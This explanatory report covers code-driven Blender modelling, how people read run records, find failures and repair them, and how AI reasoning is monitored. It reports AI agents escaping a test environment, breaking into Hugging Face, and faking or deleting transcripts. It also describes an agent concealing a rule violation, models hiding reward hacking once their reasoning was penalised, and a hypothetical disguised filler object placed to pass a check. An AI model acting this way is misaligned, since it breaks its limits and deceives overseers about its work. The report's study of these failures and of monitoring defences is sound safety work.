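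Generators probably also lead for organic forms such as animals and plants. TRELLIS's advantage in reproducing toys from pictures suggests this, although that test didn't separate organic shapes from manufactured ones. In *3DHarnessBench*, five of the models reproduced a bird's proportions and wings better once they could control the camera or take measurements. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Articraft can perform poorly on highly irregular objects. Generators may not keep this lead, given the code-writing agent's test results in *Procedura*.

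For mechanical objects, code works better than a generator when dimensions or movement matter. Holiday Robotics' tests showed this for exact dimensions, and the students' votes for Articraft also favour code, provided the model has suitable tools. Gao and colleagues compared simulations of jointed 3D models with UWM, a model that predicts video of a robot at work. Across 12 cases, the simulations always preserved the shape of a door and its handle, while UWM did so in 7 of 36 attempts. The test measured only whether rigid parts kept their shape, so a still picture would also have passed. Where only appearance matters, Holiday Robotics' tests favoured the generator.

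Code has a practical advantage for diagrams and text because the labels stay editable. It is less clear whether code also produces better finished pictures, because Willison's kākāpō poster was not compared with one from an image generator. A useful comparison would count misspelt words, wrong figures and arrows pointing to the wrong part of a diagram.

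## What a person can learn by reading the record of a run

When people call an AI system "interpretable", they may mean that they can understand the structure of its result, the sequence of actions that produced it, or the reasons for those actions. A tool-driven pipeline can make the structure and the actions readable. The reasons are harder to find, because the model that chose the actions is a large neural network.

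The desk lamp's Blender file shows that the centre of the object called "Shade" is 0.545 m above the table, and the script contains the command that put it there. Neither the structure in the file nor the action in the script explains why the model chose that height. It may have added up the heights wrongly, or it may have left a 4 cm gap for a bulb holder that it then failed to build. The reason affects the repair, since a user would lower the shade in the first case and add a holder in the second.

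A single generator usually gives a person less to read than a model that operates software by writing scripts, but a readable script is an advantage only if somebody can find the faults in it.

### What a record needs to contain

A `.blend` file doesn't show the order of the work, so a separate record of actions is needed, and a list of commands may not be enough. *TRACE* (2026) describes a planted fault in an agent that pays invoices. Company policy limits one payment route to $25,000, but the agent's instruction file contains an outdated limit of $50,000. When asked to pay a $45,000 invoice, the agent sends it to the accounts department instead of procurement. It then ignores two warnings, one that procurement must review the payment and another that approval is still pending.

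The mistake started in the instruction file, but someone who read only the agent's actions might blame the agent for ignoring the warnings. A Blender run can go wrong in the same way if the model reads documentation for an old version of the program. A useful record therefore includes the instructions and documentation the model received, as well as its tool calls, because those files may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

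The reliability of a record also depends on who writes it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated, relying mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All were small, but METR could not rule out having missed better ones.

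A coding agent with unrestricted access to a computer can edit any log on that computer, including the record of its own work. The program that passes commands to Blender should therefore write the log and store it where the model can't change it.

### How far people agree on where a run failed

Even a complete and accurate record takes effort to read. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that a single early decision can cause a run of hundreds of steps to fail. It describes tracing such runs by hand as prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency.

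*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) measured the inconsistency. Three annotators labelled the critical mistake in each of 486 failed runs. Four hundred of the runs came from a test that simulates customer service and averaged 29 steps. The other 86 came from a test of software engineering and averaged 120. The study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P* is the share of pairs of annotators who agreed and *P*ₑ is the share who would agree by chance. Complete agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. For the critical step, κ was 0.91 on the customer-service runs and 0.67 on the software runs. If chance alone would produce 10% agreement, these scores correspond to actual agreement of about 92% and 70%. For 8% of the software runs, no two of the three annotators gave the same answer.

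The two sets differed in subject as well as length, so length may not explain the whole gap. The annotators also had an advantage because they knew that every run had failed, while an ordinary user whose lamp looks fine from the front has no reason to search the script for a floating shade.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) used runs that resemble Blender work in one respect, since the agents operated other programs through MCP. Its researchers collected 100 failed runs and set aside 12 in which the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. Searching those 12 for a mistake by the agent would not have explained why they failed.

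Sometimes the mistake is something the model didn't do. Suppose it places a lamp's shade correctly at step 8, shortens the stem by 4 cm at step 20 because the user asked for a shorter lamp, and approves a misleading render at step 21. Shortening the stem was right, but the model should also have lowered the shade, and no step in the record contains that omission. One reader might blame step 20 and another step 21. *CatchBench* (2026) makes the related point that a run may contain poor steps besides the one a test marks as decisive.

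### How well language models find the faulty step

Because people are slow at this work, researchers have tried using language models to do it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the usual goal as finding the earliest step whose error causes the failure. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model picks that step. Agent accuracy is the share in which it picks a step by the right agent, which is easier because each agent may act many times.

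*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the best-known test of finding the mistake in a failed run. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Zhang and colleagues had a language model read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly choose the half more likely to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible but only 14.2% for identifying the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

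Later results are better but still modest. In *DeFA* (2026), the step-by-step method found the exact step in 22% to 27% of the Who&When runs and came within three steps about 60% of the time. A person could then read seven steps of a 50-step run instead of all 50, but would miss the mistake in about four runs out of ten. The method in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) instead returns a range of steps, calibrated to contain the mistake at a chosen rate, and a wide range indicates that the evidence is weak.

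Who&When is small and covers few kinds of task. Its successor, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the dataset's developers made each one by taking a successful run and planting an error at one step, and kept the new run only if it failed. This gives good evidence that the planted error caused the failure, without requiring people to agree on a cause.

Planted errors can be unnaturally easy to spot, however. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of these runs from an agent that plays a text game about household tasks. In one, the agent declares a book ready to be placed somewhere, although an earlier step recorded that the book wasn't there. Finding that mistake properly requires comparing the two steps. Yet a simple classifier identified the planted error in all 311 runs using only the words of one step at a time. It relied heavily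 on common words such as "already", "so" and "now".

Xu and Gao also tested language models and used a second collection, AFTraj, which mixes planted errors with mistakes that agents made on their own. In AFTraj, the system reads the run as it unfolds and has to raise its first alarm at the faulty step.

| Runs | Word classifier | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text game, planted errors | 100% | 58.8% | Not tested |
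| AFTraj, planted errors | 65.7% | 48.1% | 63.9% |
| AFTraj, natural errors | 20.0% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

The natural errors are the most relevant to debugging a real run. The language models did far better on these than the classifier but still missed almost half. There were only 55 such runs. Neither model is among today's strongest, which may do better.

Training a model specially to find errors in a run can make it less reliable. Xu and Gao fine-tuned small models on the text-game runs, and the models' accuracy rose to nearly 100%. But in these runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 lost about 4. A studio that trained a checker on planted Blender faults could similarly get excellent test scores from a checker that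 fails on real faults.

Some scores can also make a useless method look good. On Aegis, a test of identifying which agents in a group were at fault, blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, nearly the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When an answer had to name exactly the right agents, blaming everyone was right 1.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 was right 20.7% of the time. If the critic in a six-agent system like LL3M reports a loose chair leg and the coder doesn't fix it, telling the user that all six agents may be responsible doesn't help.

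*RecordRoute* (2026) lists further tests, including MP-Bench, which covers failures with ambiguous causes, and LongRCA, which covers root causes in long runs.

### Records that are too long to read

A three-part lamp needs about ten lines of Python, but a detailed object may need several hundred. At 20 seconds a line, a 400-line script would take more than two hours to read. Most people would look at the finished object instead, which is usually a better use of their time when the faults are visible. The script becomes more useful once they have noticed a fault and know which part to search for.

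In OpenAI's incident, investigators read the transcripts only after the attack, so they could explain it but not prevent it. The company later reported that its system for monitoring written reasoning would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but as Henry points out, the system wasn't running at the time.

Software can shorten the work by checking the record first and showing people only the suspicious parts. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, a method that has a language model write rules that a correct run should satisfy. It checks every step against these rules, then gives another model a list of the violations and where they occurred. For the lamp, a rule might be that the shade's lower edge must meet the top of the stem. Geometry software could apply that rule after every change, and the user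 would see one failed check instead of 40 steps. The method depends on a person or model writing the right rule.

A summary in ordinary language is shorter still, but the model operating the software may write a misleading one. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent from an official Google tutorial that received an unexpected response from a tool. In its written reasoning, the agent recognised a rule that applied and a way to comply with it. It broke the rule anyway and wrote the user a message that concealed this. A person who read only that message would have missed the violation.

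Comparing two versions of a script is safer than asking the model what changed, because ordinary software can do the comparison. If the model lowers the shade, the comparison shows one altered number. This works well only if the model edits the existing script. If it rewrites the script with new variable names, nearly every line appears to have changed, even if the lamp looks the same. Comparing the objects instead, as WorldSmith does, avoids that problem.

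A pipeline can also save a render after each step, so the user can scroll through them and easily see when a wig became too large or a chair lost a leg. But each render shows the scene from only one viewpoint, and a whole series from Blender's default camera could still hide the gap under the shade. The researchers who labelled the MCP runs built a display to help them trace errors. This suggests that plain logs were awkward to work with, though it doesn't show how much the display helped.

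A trial could measure how much the record of a run helps people find faults. Researchers could plant silent faults in some Blender runs, leave others sound, and divide ordinary Blender users into groups. One group would get only the finished file, and others would also get the script, a summary, a series of pictures or a comparison with the previous version. The trial would count the faults each group found, the false alarms they raised and the minutes they took. Accuracy scores for language models can't replace such a trial, because a model that finds the faulty step may still fail to convince the person reading its report.

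### What the model's written reasoning adds

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. For the lamp, the chain of thought might contain the sum that produced 0.545, which would show the user whether the model made an arithmetic error or left out the bulb holder.

Written reasoning can make mistakes much easier to find. When Xu and Gao removed it from the text-game runs, three language models' accuracy at finding the planted errors fell from 56–59% to 11–15%. These errors were largely in the reasoning, so the loss would probably be smaller elsewhere. Still, *TRAJDEBUG* found that reasoning was also the most common source of natural failures, accounting for 61% in customer service and 57% in software.

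Reading the record can also help expose cheating. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports a 2025 experiment by OpenAI in which one model monitored another for quitting a program's tests early so that the program appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the actions caught 60% of cases, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time, according to Naru News. Written reasoning can therefore help a person find problems, but it can't show that there were none.

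The record may also become less informative if models write out less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it do some of its thinking outside the usual written sequence. A future model operating Blender might produce an excellent script with almost no explanation.

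A model that can solve harder problems internally has less need to write clear notes, which is a problem for Müller's conjecture that hard tasks make models work legibly.

### What happened when a penalty reached the reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing without making the model behave better. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, was wrongly affecting the model's written reasoning.

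Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from the accompanying safety report. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% rise in signs of hacking reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, it would take 126 at the end. The number missing from its reasoning would rise from about 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned would fall only from about 89 to 80. But someone who counted hacking-related words would think hacking had fallen by more than half.

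The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which makes it more likely that the penalty caused the change. OpenAI's 2025 research similarly found that penalising a model's reasoning reduced cheating, but some cheating continued and the model stopped mentioning it. Google gives its result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

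The same thing could happen with action records if developers use them for training. For example, a model operating the software might earn a reward when a geometry check finds no gap between a lamp's shade and its stem. The model could lower the shade, or it could leave the shade floating and fill the gap with a thin transparent cylinder. At first, its script might include the comment "filler so the contact check passes". If a reviewer penalises such comments, the model may learn to leave them out and name the cylinder "Bracket", while still using it to fill the gap.

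Even then, the cylinder has to exist in the scene to pass the check, so somebody who lists the objects can find it. A model can act on reasons it leaves out of its written reasoning, but it has to run an operation to get its effect. It can still make the operation harder to recognise, for instance by putting it in a long function with a harmless name.

Developers should be especially careful when they choose old records as examples for fine-tuning. In the rough calculation above, rejecting every record in which the model mentions a shortcut would remove 80 shortcuts and keep the 46 it didn't mention, so the new model would learn only from shortcuts that go unmentioned. It is safer to judge the saved scene with checks that don't depend on the model's comments, and to leave the reasoning out of the score so that people can still use it to investigate.

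### What research on the insides of networks can show

Reading a model's reasoning is different from reading what the network computes. Each step of the network's calculation produces long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where its interpretability team publishes, states that "nobody really knows" how large language models work internally.

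For years Lindsey's team tried to explain networks fully, by dividing them into understandable components and describing how these interact, but this proved difficult. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team had moved toward work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting bad behaviour that a model doesn't mention and finding its causes. A year earlier, Smith had described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The DeepMind team found that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that carry out long tasks in complex environments, and a long Blender session is such a task.

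One of the more promising tools turns activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models to work as a pair. The verbaliser *V* receives an activation *h* and writes a description of it. The reconstructor *R* receives only the description and tries to recover the activation:

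*ĥ* = *R*(*V*(*h*)).

Training brings *ĥ* closer to *h*. If a description leaves out something important, the reconstructor has less information to use, so the verbaliser learns to write more informative descriptions. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so the researchers checked them with other methods. While examining Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

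Such a tool might show whether the model driving the software had noticed the gap under the shade before it declared the lamp finished. Lindsey writes that these tools already support monitors at Anthropic but are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

Other researchers are more optimistic about understanding networks directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that individual neurons, a network's small units, are much easier to understand than most of the field had believed. One famous neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers concluded that networks mix unrelated ideas. Cammarata blames much of the apparent mixing on flaws in the network's design, and in an improved version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight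 language model, he estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses have one main function and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. In a reply titled *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but notes that nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether it applies to closed models with secret designs. Knowing what each neuron responds to would also not be enough to explain why a model chose 0.545, since that choice depends on many neurons acting together.

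These methods could also be used on single generators, since nothing about a generator makes its neurons harder to study than those of a language model that operates software. If researchers found the components that determine the number of fingers on a statue, they could examine those components' activity when a statue comes out with six. The networks Cammarata studied recognise pictures rather than make them, so his results don't show that this would be easy. Methods developed for language models are most likely to carry over to the general models that Qwen-Image-2.0 and Ideogram 4.0 use to interpret requests.

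Some parts of a generator's work can already be read. A user of Qwen-Image-2.0 who got a six-fingered statue could check whether the expanded description asked for six fingers. With TRELLIS.2, a developer can check whether the first network's grid ever contained a lamp's missing stem. Anyone with the model's weights can also change one word of the request and run the generator again with the same random seed. If the stem appears or disappears when only that word changes, that is good evidence about the cause, though it doesn't explain how the network produced the effect.

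What a person can learn about a run also depends on their access to the model. A studio that operates Blender through a closed model can read every script the model writes, but only the model's developer can examine its activations, and even the developer may lose that access. When METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, it could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

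## Repairing a run that has gone wrong

A good repair corrects the fault and keeps the parts that were already right. The desk lamp is an easy case because its only fault is that the shade floats 4 cm above the stem.

### Three ways to fix the lamp

A user who can read Python can fix the lamp by changing 0.545 to 0.505 in the shade's row. Running the script from a new Blender file then builds a lamp whose shade rests on the stem. The base and stem stay the same because their numbers haven't changed. Running the script inside the saved lamp file fails with a `KeyError`, because the script's second line tries to remove a cube that the first run already removed. If the user deletes that line, Blender builds a second lamp in the same place as the first.

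An artist can fix the fault in a few seconds without reading any code. With the shade selected, typing G, Z, −0.04 and Enter moves it down by 4 cm. But the script still contains 0.545, so the gap will return the next time somebody runs it.

The model can also make the repair, provided it receives a picture that shows the gap. The gap isn't visible from Blender's default camera, so the loop has to supply a side view. The model may then change the same number as the user did, or it may lengthen the stem from 0.40 m to 0.44 m, which closes the gap but makes the lamp 0.62 m tall instead of 0.58 m. The new render would look fine, so only someone who remembered asking for a 0.40 m stem would notice the mistake.

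A more durable repair is to have the script calculate the shade's height from the parts below it, as 0.03 + 0.40 + 0.15 / 2 = 0.505 m. The shade then moves if the stem's length changes. This takes more thought than changing a number and is mainly worth it for objects that people expect to revise.

### How much a generator's edits disturb the rest

Someone whose generated lamp has a floating shade can try again, mask the shade and regenerate that area, or type an instruction such as "lower the shade". Trying again takes little time when the request is simple. If one lamp in five is good enough, the user needs five attempts on average, which would take TRELLIS.2 about a minute and a half at its middle resolution. But the number of attempts needed grows quickly with the number of requirements. If five features each come out right half the time, independently of one another, only one lamp in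 32 has them all. Generating 32 lamps would take about nine minutes, and the user would also have to inspect them.

Masks and instructions are meant to keep the good parts. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* measures how well this works by averaging the change in pixels outside the object that the user wanted to edit:

off-target change = sum of |new − old| outside the object / number of pixels outside it.

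*Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that the editing model FLUX.1 Kontext scored 0.204 on 600 examples, where zero would mean that nothing beyond the requested edit had changed. The score also rises if the whole picture shifts slightly, which a viewer may not mind.

Small unintended changes can build up over several edits, because each edit starts from the previous generated picture. *ACEdit* (Dorfman, Goren and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 252 chains of ten local edits to real photographs, such as recolouring or removing an object. A vision model rated how well the final picture kept everything the instructions didn't mention, on a scale from 1 to 5. The editing model FLUX.2 Klein scored 3.03. In some of the team's other examples, colours shifted and fine detail disappeared even though most of the instructions were "keep the image as is".

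To reduce the damage, Dorfman and colleagues trained the model on chains of its own edits to synthetic pictures. A second model guided the training. It worked from the original picture and all the instructions so far, so it didn't inherit the accumulated errors. The score rose to 3.85, and the model followed instructions about as well as before. When the team also gave the editing model the original picture, the score reached 4.08, but the model started to reverse earlier edits. It turned a stool yellow and later turned it blue again. Even the better version removed a hiker's sunglasses when told to make the hiker smile.

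Users may not notice this kind of damage. According to *Agent Banana* (2026), each picture in a series can look realistic while areas that were meant to stay the same drift toward the generator's typical textures. One common measure of similarity even improved as the drift continued. *EdiVal-Agent* (2025) tested how well older commercial models preserved unedited content. On one measure, between the first edit and the third, Google's Nano Banana fell from 90% to 84% and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 fell from 73% to 67%.

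When software edits a picture, it can copy every pixel outside a mask from the original. Keeping the rest of a generated 3D object unchanged is harder. In *EditFlow3D*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) made 200 edits to 100 objects with generators that, like TRELLIS.2, work in stages. A mask can limit where the first stage changes the shape, but the later stages, which add detail and materials, work from a picture of the edited object that influences the whole object. The team's system therefore nudges the unmasked parts back toward the original at every step of those later stages.

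Renders of the unmasked parts scored 28.0 decibels for similarity to the original without the nudging, and 36.5 with it. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so the squared error with nudging was roughly a seventh of the error without it. Copying the old data directly into the unmasked parts left broken fragments around a hat in one example and corrupted the surface of a cabinet in another. Forty people compared the new system with four others, and chose it as the best at preserving the original in 49% of cases.

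*Velocity-Space 3D Asset Editing* (2026) also suggests that a mask doesn't guarantee better results. It compares two editors over 50 edits: VoxHammer, which needs a mask, and Nano3D, which doesn't. VoxHammer did better on shape, but Nano3D did better on pixel similarity.

Changing one number in the lamp's script leaves the base and stem exactly where they were. A generator can't do this unless its output is already in separate pieces. The advantage disappears if the model rewrites the whole script to make the change.

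### Errors that stop a script

The model can use an error message to try a correction without looking at the scene. 3DCodeBench is the largest test of such repairs in Blender.

Gao and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google Research and the University of Southern California chose 212 object categories from Infinigen, a program that generates natural and indoor scenes. Each category had a reference script checked by people, with a median length of 387 lines. Twelve models wrote scripts for Blender 5.0 from a description or four pictures. A script passed if it finished within four minutes and left at least one mesh that Blender could render. On a single attempt at their best settings, the models passed between 46% and 91% of the time.

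For 11 of the models, the team then allowed up to two retries after a failure. Each retry was a fresh request containing the original task, the failed script and up to 3,000 characters of Blender's error output. The average pass rate rose from 69.2% to 97.2% according to the paper's table of retry results, or from 70.2% to 97.4% according to its text. After the retries, every model passed at least 92% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 passed every time. For the seven paid models with published costs, the retries cost about 8 cents per failed script.

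About 90% of the original failures came from commands that didn't match Blender 5.0, often because the model had learned an older version. Such mistakes are usually easy to correct once the error message identifies them, but the message accounts for fewer recoveries than the totals suggest. In a breakdown for nine models, 549 of 942 recoveries came from a new attempt made without the error message, and the other 393 used it. With GPT-5.5, 21 of 24 recoveries needed no message.

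Much of the improvement came from trying again, which a generator's user can do too. Starting over loses little when a short script crashes before it has built anything useful, but in a long session, a completely new script could change parts that the user had already approved.

Gao and colleagues next tested nine models in their developers' own coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent had 10 to 15 minutes to write, run and edit a script for one object. The agents got more scripts to run, raising the average pass rate from 71.6% to 99.5%, but did not bring the shapes closer to the targets. On objects that a model could build both with and without an agent, using the agent lowered the average Uni3D similarity by 0.003 and raised the Chamfer distance by 0.001, both slightly worse.

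A repair can remove an error message but leave the result wrong. *EZBlender* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Blender system that divides an edit among agents for shape, materials, lighting, camera and background. When a script fails, a debugging agent fixes it locally, so the rest of the work can continue without a new plan. One of the agent's methods is to replace an unsafe value with a default. Suppose the user asked for blue light and the script gives the colour in a form that Blender rejects. Restoring the default would make the script run, but the light would be white. Similarly, LL3M's coding agent sometimes deleted the line that caused an error. A repair should therefore end with a check that the result still does what the user asked.

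### Faults that Blender does not report

Many of the scripts that passed in 3DCodeBench produced disconnected or floating parts. Blender raises no error for these, so retrying after an error never fixes them. Gao and colleagues instead gave the model its script and four renders of the object, and let it either accept the result or rewrite the script, up to twice. They tested this on five cheaper models.

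For objects built from a written description, revising slightly improved the match between renders and text, by 0.003 to 0.009 on a similarity scale that runs up to 1. For objects built from pictures, four of the five models did slightly worse after revising, and the fifth gained 0.013. The score may have missed some good repairs, because when the team inspected a sample of the apparent losses, several of the objects looked better than before.

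Revising also broke working scripts. On picture-based tasks, the system restored the earlier version whenever a new one failed to render, so a failed revision did not leave the user with nothing. Gao and colleagues report that this happened in 11% of cases for the most cautious model and in more than a quarter for the smaller ones.

More rounds of revision may not help either. *From Idea to Co-Creation* presents the system whose rules forbid deleting objects. In it, a planner agent sets out the steps, an actor carries them out in Blender, and a critic reviews the result. Quality often stopped improving or declined after about three rounds, partly because the actor didn't always follow the critic's feedback.

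### What happens when people step in

The same planner, actor and critic system lets a person join at any stage. A user might ask for a round table instead of a square one, or for a wooden surface. *From Idea to Co-Creation* describes such intervention as helpful, but doesn't compare runs with and without it. Its tests, published in January 2026, covered a simple cake, table and car, and two or three people rated the results. The paper also reports that the agents sometimes didn't act on the person's input.

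Better evidence comes from work outside 3D modelling. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), 13 people at an American industrial research lab corrected faulty plans for teams of AI agents. Each person had eight questions to answer, such as how far apart two award-winning players were born. The software showed each plan as a chart of connected steps. In the basic version, participants could comment on the whole plan or change steps by hand. An advanced version also let them comment on a selected part or have a model merge and split steps.

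Plans were slightly better with the basic version than with the advanced one, contrary to what the researchers expected. The extra features still had some benefits. Commenting on a selected part took fewer exchanges, and having the model merge or split steps took less mental effort than doing it by hand. Ten of the 13 participants checked the plan before running anything, but as participants tired, they began to accept plausible results that they would have checked earlier. A Blender user who approves 30 changes in an afternoon may do the same.

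Debuggers give people more control over a failed run. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) introduces AGDebugger, which lets a user return to an earlier message between agents, edit it and continue from there. In the first part of its study, six Microsoft researchers and graduate students looked for errors in two failed runs. They described the errors equally well with AGDebugger and with a simpler version that couldn't rewind. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before editing anything.

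Eight other people from the company then tried to repair a run. They had 30 minutes and a list of the errors that the first group had found. One task was to find a statistic about a player on the 1977 New York Yankees baseball team. Two of the eight reached the right answer. The participants still rated the rewind feature 4.9 out of 5 on average, so people may value being able to rewind even when it doesn't fix the run. Several said that changing a message helped them understand the agents.

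Hutter and Pradel (2026), in *AgentStepper*, tested a debugger for agents that write software. It can pause a run before each action, let the user edit the next command, and show how the code has changed. Six students and six PhD candidates took part. Half used the debugger, and the others read the logs in an ordinary code editor. The debugger barely affected how well people answered questions about a run, with median scores of 67% and 64%. But participants with the debugger found the bug in six of ten attempts, compared with two of twelve for the others.

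In one of those bugs, a tool reported that it had changed the code when it hadn't. The logs repeated the false report, but the debugger's saved versions showed that the code was unchanged. A Blender debugger could expose a similar silent fault by showing the user that an object hadn't moved after a command to move it.

These 12 participants, all students or PhD candidates, had to identify the bugs but not fix them. *Cocoa* (2024) cites earlier research which found that stepping in during a run can greatly improve an agent's performance but is mentally demanding. None of these studies had professional 3D artists repair a failed Blender run, so it is unclear whether artists would save time by stepping in rather than fixing the final file or starting again.

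### Undo, checkpoints and version control

The simplest repair is undo. Blender keeps 32 undo steps by default and discards them when it closes. A user who wants to undo step 8 of a 40-step run must also undo the 32 later steps, so undo works best for recent mistakes. A change made by a script may also have no undo step of its own. In both Blender and Cinema 4D, the person who writes the script or the tool that runs it has to add one. Maxon did this for its MCP server, so users can undo the model's changes.

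Checkpoints last longer because they are saved files. If a six-hour run goes wrong at the end of the fifth hour, a user with checkpoints every 30 minutes has to repeat at most an hour and a half of work. Checkpoints take up space, though. A 500 MB scene saved after each of 40 steps would occupy 20 GB, and each copy may still depend on image files stored elsewhere.

Restoring a scene doesn't restore the conversation the model is working from. If a user returns to a checkpoint from before the lamp had a shade, the conversation may still contain a message saying the shade is finished. The model then has to inspect the scene again before continuing. AGDebugger avoids part of this problem by saving each agent's state before every message, along with the conversation.

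Version control works well for scripts. Git, the most common version control system, stores each saved version and shows which lines changed. A user can often reverse one old change while keeping later ones, provided they don't affect the same lines. AgentStepper uses version control to record an agent's changes to code as they happen. Git can also store `.blend` files, but it can't show their differences as readable lines or merge two people's edits to them.

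### When a repair conflicts with other work

A fix to an early step can spoil something that came later. Suppose that, before anyone notices the gap, the model's script hangs a row of tassels at 0.47 m, the height of the shade's lower edge. When the user lowers the shade, its edge moves to 0.43 m and the tassels are left 4 cm too high. The script can avoid this by making the shade the tassels' parent, as in LL3M's ceiling lamp.

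*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* compared ways of repairing 1,150 deliberately broken plans. When a model rewrote only the faulty part, every other step stayed the same, but in 28 cases the new part no longer connected to the rest. Letting the model see the full plan reduced this to 16 cases. Rewriting the whole plan always produced one whose parts connected, but it occasionally changed steps that had been fine.

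A plan's steps can also connect properly and still give the wrong answer. On mathematical questions, plans with a local fix gave the right answer 54.5% of the time, compared with 84% for plans that the model rewrote in full. When the repair added a step, the figures were 13% for local fixes and 86% for full rewrites. The later steps in the locally fixed plans probably kept using the old result. A local repair therefore protects sound work best when that work doesn't depend on the faulty part.

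Rerunning a script can also overwrite manual edits. Suppose an artist opens the lamp file, lowers the shade to close the gap and paints it. If somebody then runs the original script from a new file, it saves a new lamp under the same file name, with the gap and without the paint. By default, Blender keeps one earlier version of a file when saving, so the artist can still recover the painted lamp. Running the script a second time would replace that copy too.

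*From Idea to Co-Creation* requires a model to modify existing objects, which solves only part of this problem. The shade would keep its paint, but a script that still contains 0.545 would raise the shade again. To keep a manual edit, somebody has to copy it into the script or stop the script from changing that property. A studio can also stop running the script after a certain point and have the artists work only on the `.blend` file. This protects their work, but they can no longer make changes by editing numbers in the script.

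### What nobody can undo

Blender's undo reverses changes to the scene but not to the rest of the computer, which a Python script can often reach. A script meant to clear out old renders could delete a folder of photographs, and undo would not bring them back. The script may also be able to delete checkpoints and backups, so a user should keep at least one copy where the model has no access.

Actions on outside systems are even harder to reverse. A model could email an unfinished design to a client, or spend a user's credits with a 3D generation service. AGDebugger's checkpoints for its web-browsing agent contain little more than the page address and the position on the page, so returning to one doesn't cancel an order the agent placed. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into other organisations' real systems, and no checkpoint could reverse those break-ins.

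A sandbox is a restricted environment, such as a virtual machine, that limits damage in advance by keeping a program away from the user's other files. It can also block the internet. Gao and colleagues tested their reference scripts in Blender this way. The user has to copy in every texture, font and add-on the job needs, and may have trouble giving the sandbox access to the graphics processor. Blocking the internet also prevents the model from downloading objects or calling an online generator, but a model may be able to misuse any connections the user allows.

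Another protection is to restrict the commands a model can use. In 3DCodeBench, the models' instructions allowed only Blender's own modules and some mathematical and standard Python libraries, and ruled out reading files or using the network. 3DHarnessBench likewise forbade models with full access from copying the target. A model can break these rules, so the program that runs its script has to enforce them. Even then, a script can overwrite files through Blender's own module. A set of narrow tools is safer, but a model that can only add and move shapes can't do much of what makes Blender useful.

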